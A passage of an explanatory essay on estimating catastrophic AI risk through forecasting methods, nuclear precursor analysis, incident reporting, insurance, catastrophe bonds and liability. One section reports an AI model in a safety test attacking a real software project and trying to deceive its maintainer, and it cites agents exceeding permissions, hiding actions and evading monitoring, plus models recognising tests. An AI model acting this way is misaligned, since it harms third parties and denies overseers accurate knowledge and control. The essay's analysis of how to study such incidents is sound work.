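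This can reward honesty because someone who expects the other group to do careful work can best predict its answer by estimating the truth. But it can also reward laziness. Suppose three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all do serious research and say 500 million, or all say zero without doing any work. In either case, nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues show that the lazy outcome disappears if everyone knows that at least one forecaster will always do the research.

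They tested the idea on 1,284 people, who predicted things like the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases a few weeks ahead. One group could win money for a good Brier score, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group got no reward for accuracy. Their median errors were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively (lower is better), so people who tried to match the panel did about as well as those who tried to predict the truth. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes people thought possible, those matching the panel did slightly worse.

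*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls the results very promising but notes that the experiment didn't quite test reciprocal scoring. Participants predicted an expert panel's forecasts, whereas in the full method two groups predict each other's forecasts. The questions were also ordinary ones whose answers were known within a month.

For AI catastrophes, the biggest weakness is private information. A forecaster who knows something that the other group doesn't will score better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same fact, there is a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. But outsiders have almost no chance of finding a test result that a lab has kept secret, no matter how many of them there are.

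The method also can't correct a mistake that everyone shares. In the 2022 tournament, the people who were best at predicting other participants' views gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk. They may have been wiser, or they may just have had typical opinions, since people tend to assume that others think as they do, and someone with typical opinions can therefore predict the crowd well without knowing more about the danger. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock still think such methods could be very valuable even if they improved forecasts only one to five years ahead, because so many lives are at stake.

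### Near misses at nuclear plants

Unlike forecasts, which measure people's beliefs about danger, near misses are evidence about the danger itself. The nuclear industry has the best-developed way of using near misses as evidence.

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and let cooling water escape. The operators took about 25 minutes to realise what had happened and close off the leak, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*. An engineer at the company that had designed the reactor warned that operators needed clearer instructions, but nobody acted on it. Thirteen months after the warning, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there took more than two hours to notice, and about half the reactor core melted.

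The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program a few months after that accident. As the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains, analysts start with the reports that plants must file whenever something important goes wrong. They discard about 85% as minor. For each of the rest, they calculate how likely damage to the reactor core was, given what had already failed.

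Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid, and one of its two backup generators fails to start. If the other generator fails 5% of the time, and the operators then restore power too late in one case out of ten, the chance of core damage is 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5%. The NRC calls an event a precursor if this chance is above one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is above one in a thousand. One of the worst, with an estimated 30% chance of core damage, happened at Rancho Seco in California in 1978, when the operators misjudged how much water was in a steam generator because of faulty instruments.

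Analysts can estimate the accident rate without waiting for accidents by adding up these probabilities and dividing by the number of years that reactors have run. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) reports that the first study reviewed about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. The estimated rate of severe core damage was 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years. The estimate for 1980 and 1981, after changes prompted by Three Mile Island, was 0.16 per 1,000. By the rule of three, it would take nearly 19,000 reactor-years without severe core damage to show that the rate was that low.

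The number of precursors per year hadn't fallen, but they had become less dangerous, so counting them would have missed the improvement. Counting would also mislead in recent years. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors over ten years, two of which accounted for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of those two carried as much risk as 67 of the others.

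Like other nuclear risk assessments, this method can make a near miss look harmless if its models leave out the way it could have led to disaster. Most of the NRC's models still leave out fires and floods that start inside the plant, so analysts have to judge those separately. Sattison also warns against reading long-term trends into the reports, because the programme has changed its criteria and models many times.

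### The wrong numbers at Texas City

BP also had plenty of safety data before the Texas City explosion, including the falling injury rate that misled it. *Impact of BP Baker Report* (Rodriguez, 2011) distinguishes the safety of workers' everyday behaviour from process safety, which means keeping dangerous chemicals under control. BP's injury figures mostly measured the safety of everyday behaviour. According to a Department of Energy (2007) summary of the expert panel's findings, relying on those figures gave the company a false sense of confidence. BP might therefore have been more careful with no safety figures at all.

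The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004 involving the same vent system that released the fuel in 2005. Two had caused fires, and in the other six a cloud of flammable vapour had formed near the ground. These incidents were better warnings than slips and falls because they could have led to the same kind of disaster. The board recommended that BP improve its incident reporting and adopt new safety indicators.

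An AI lab could make BP's mistake by tracking how often its models give rude or false answers. Those figures are easy to collect, and customers care about them. But if the lab fears that an AI agent will escape human control, it would learn more by counting how often agents exceed their permissions, hide what they have done, or interfere with monitoring.

### Learning from misbehaving AI agents

Some of that information is now public. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June. In July, during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model attacked a real software project and tried to deceive its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

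Treating the July incident as a precursor means asking which protections failed and how likely the rest were to fail. The testers had given the model internet access and turned off its safeguards against hacking. The incident therefore showed that the model's own restraint was inadequate, but not whether the safeguards would have stopped the attack. The incident was much less alarming if they would have blocked 99% of such attacks than if they would have blocked half.

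Nobody yet understands loss of control well enough to calculate the chance that such an attack would grow into a catastrophe. Researchers could still rank incidents by how many protections failed and how much harm the model could have done if the rest had failed too.

Unlike nuclear engineers, AI researchers can repeat an incident as often as they like. The institute replayed the July scenario and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The improvement may therefore be partly real and partly a result of the models having learned to recognise tests.

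### More danger or more candour?

It would be easy to conclude from 19 published cases that OpenAI's agents are unusually dangerous. But the number of reports depends on how many incidents happen, how many the lab notices, and how many it publishes. Consider two invented labs:

| | Incidents | Share noticed | Share of those published | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 100 | 20% | 25% | 5 |
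| Lab B | 40 | 75% | 67% | 20 |

Lab B publishes four times as many reports despite having fewer than half as many incidents. A rise in reports at a single lab is just as ambiguous. The cluster of cases at OpenAI in May and June could mean that OpenAI's agents became more dangerous, or that staff searched those months more thoroughly.

American nuclear plants largely avoid this problem because the law requires them to report, inspectors work permanently on site, and the penalties are severe. Sattison describes compliance as "virtually absolute". AI labs have much more discretion. California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, but three of the law's four categories apply only after someone has been harmed. The fourth covers models that deceive their developers in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, so the law doesn't cover most near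 misses.

Researchers can estimate how many incidents a lab has missed by having two teams search the same records separately. If one team finds 20 incidents, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the second team found half of the first team's incidents. If it also found half of all the incidents, there were about 30 in total. Biologists use much the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate will be too low if some incidents are so well hidden that both teams tend to miss them, which is a particular worry with models that conceal what they do.

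It would also help to know how much work the agents did, because nineteen incidents in a million tasks would be more worrying than nineteen in a billion. A lab that finds most of its own incidents is probably in a better position than one that hears about them from victims, even if the totals are the same.

### What an insurance premium can reveal

Insurers pay for disasters, so they have to estimate the risk in advance. Suppose an insurer thinks a lab has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of insured harm. The expected cost is $1 million a year, and the insurer might charge $3 million to cover its expenses and possible errors in its estimate. If the lab then adopts a safeguard that halves the risk, it can ask for a lower premium. This rewards caution before any accident happens, and the insurer loses money if it misjudges the risk.

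However, a premium reflects only what the policy covers. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks. An insurer with that limit loses the same amount whether the harm is $1 billion or $10 trillion, so it has no reason to estimate which is more likely. Most of the premium may also reflect ordinary claims, such as lawsuits over copyright or bad advice. The premium for a policy that paid only for losses above, say, $5 billion would be better evidence about the risk of extreme losses.

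Nuclear power shows what can happen when the largest possible losses are too big for insurers. In the 1950s, American insurers would cover only $60 million per plant, and companies were unwilling to build reactors if an accident could ruin them. Congress responded in 1957 by limiting their liability. Under the current law, each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the extra cost, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress decides what to do. The Japanese government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima accident would cost about $190 billion, roughly twelve times the American total.

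Because of the cap, the price of nuclear insurance doesn't reflect the risk of the worst accidents. But the shared payment gives owners a reason to watch one another, since they would all lose money if the most careless one had an accident. Frontier labs would have a similar reason if they had to share the cost of an AI disaster.

AI poses an additional problem because one faulty model can harm many customers at once. Suppose an insurer sells policies to 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer will almost always pay between $70 million and $130 million. If all the companies use the same model and any failure affects all of them, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. The average payout is $100 million in both cases, but the second could bankrupt the insurer.

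This helps explain what insurers will and won't cover. Munich Re has insured companies against poorly performing AI since 2018, and in 2025 newer firms such as Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company began offering cover for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents. These policies cover fairly common failures with limited costs. Also in 2025, three large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from some of their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers exclude risks they can't price, so these exclusions don't show that insurers think a catastrophe is likely.

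### Bonds that pay out after a disaster

Catastrophe bonds let investors take on risks that are too large for insurers. An insurer worried about hurricanes might sell $100 million of bonds at a high interest rate. The investors get their money back unless a sufficiently severe hurricane strikes before the bonds mature, in which case the insurer keeps the money.

The interest rate depends partly on how likely investors think the disaster is. If they see a 2% chance each year of losing everything, they will want at least 2 percentage points more than a safe bond pays, and usually several more for taking the risk. So a bond that pays 6 points extra doesn't imply a 6% chance of disaster. But if two labs sold bonds on the same terms, and one had to pay 9 points extra while the other paid 6, investors would presumably consider the first lab more dangerous.

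In this respect, such bonds would be much better than shares. A shareholder weighs the chance of a catastrophe against enormous possible profits, while a bondholder gets the same interest however well the lab does. Bondholders also lose everything as soon as a disaster meets the bond's conditions, so the bond's price doesn't depend on whether the lab could afford to pay for all the harm.

The payout conditions would be hard to write for AI. Seismologists can quickly agree on the strength of an earthquake, but investigators might argue for years about whether a model caused an epidemic. The World Bank had trouble even with a simpler case. In 2017 it sold pandemic bonds with detailed conditions about deaths and the spread of disease. They paid out about $196 million for COVID-19, but not until April 2020, more than a month after the World Health Organization had called it a pandemic. Such bonds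 also couldn't price extinction, for the same reason that shares can't.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts should charge AI developers for uninsurable risks when a smaller accident reveals them. Suppose a model causes $1 million of harm in an incident that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm from the disaster was $100 million, so the court could add that to the damages. The lab would then pay for the risk before a disaster could destroy or bankrupt it.

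A court would need something like the NRC's precursor analysis to estimate that 1 in 10,000, and nobody can yet do such an analysis for AI. Labs would also have a strong reason to hide near misses that could cost them $100 million each. American aviation has dealt with a similar conflict since the 1970s by letting pilots report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which doesn't enforce the rules. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. A similar system for AI could protect labs that report near misses quickly and reserve the largest damages for those that conceal them.
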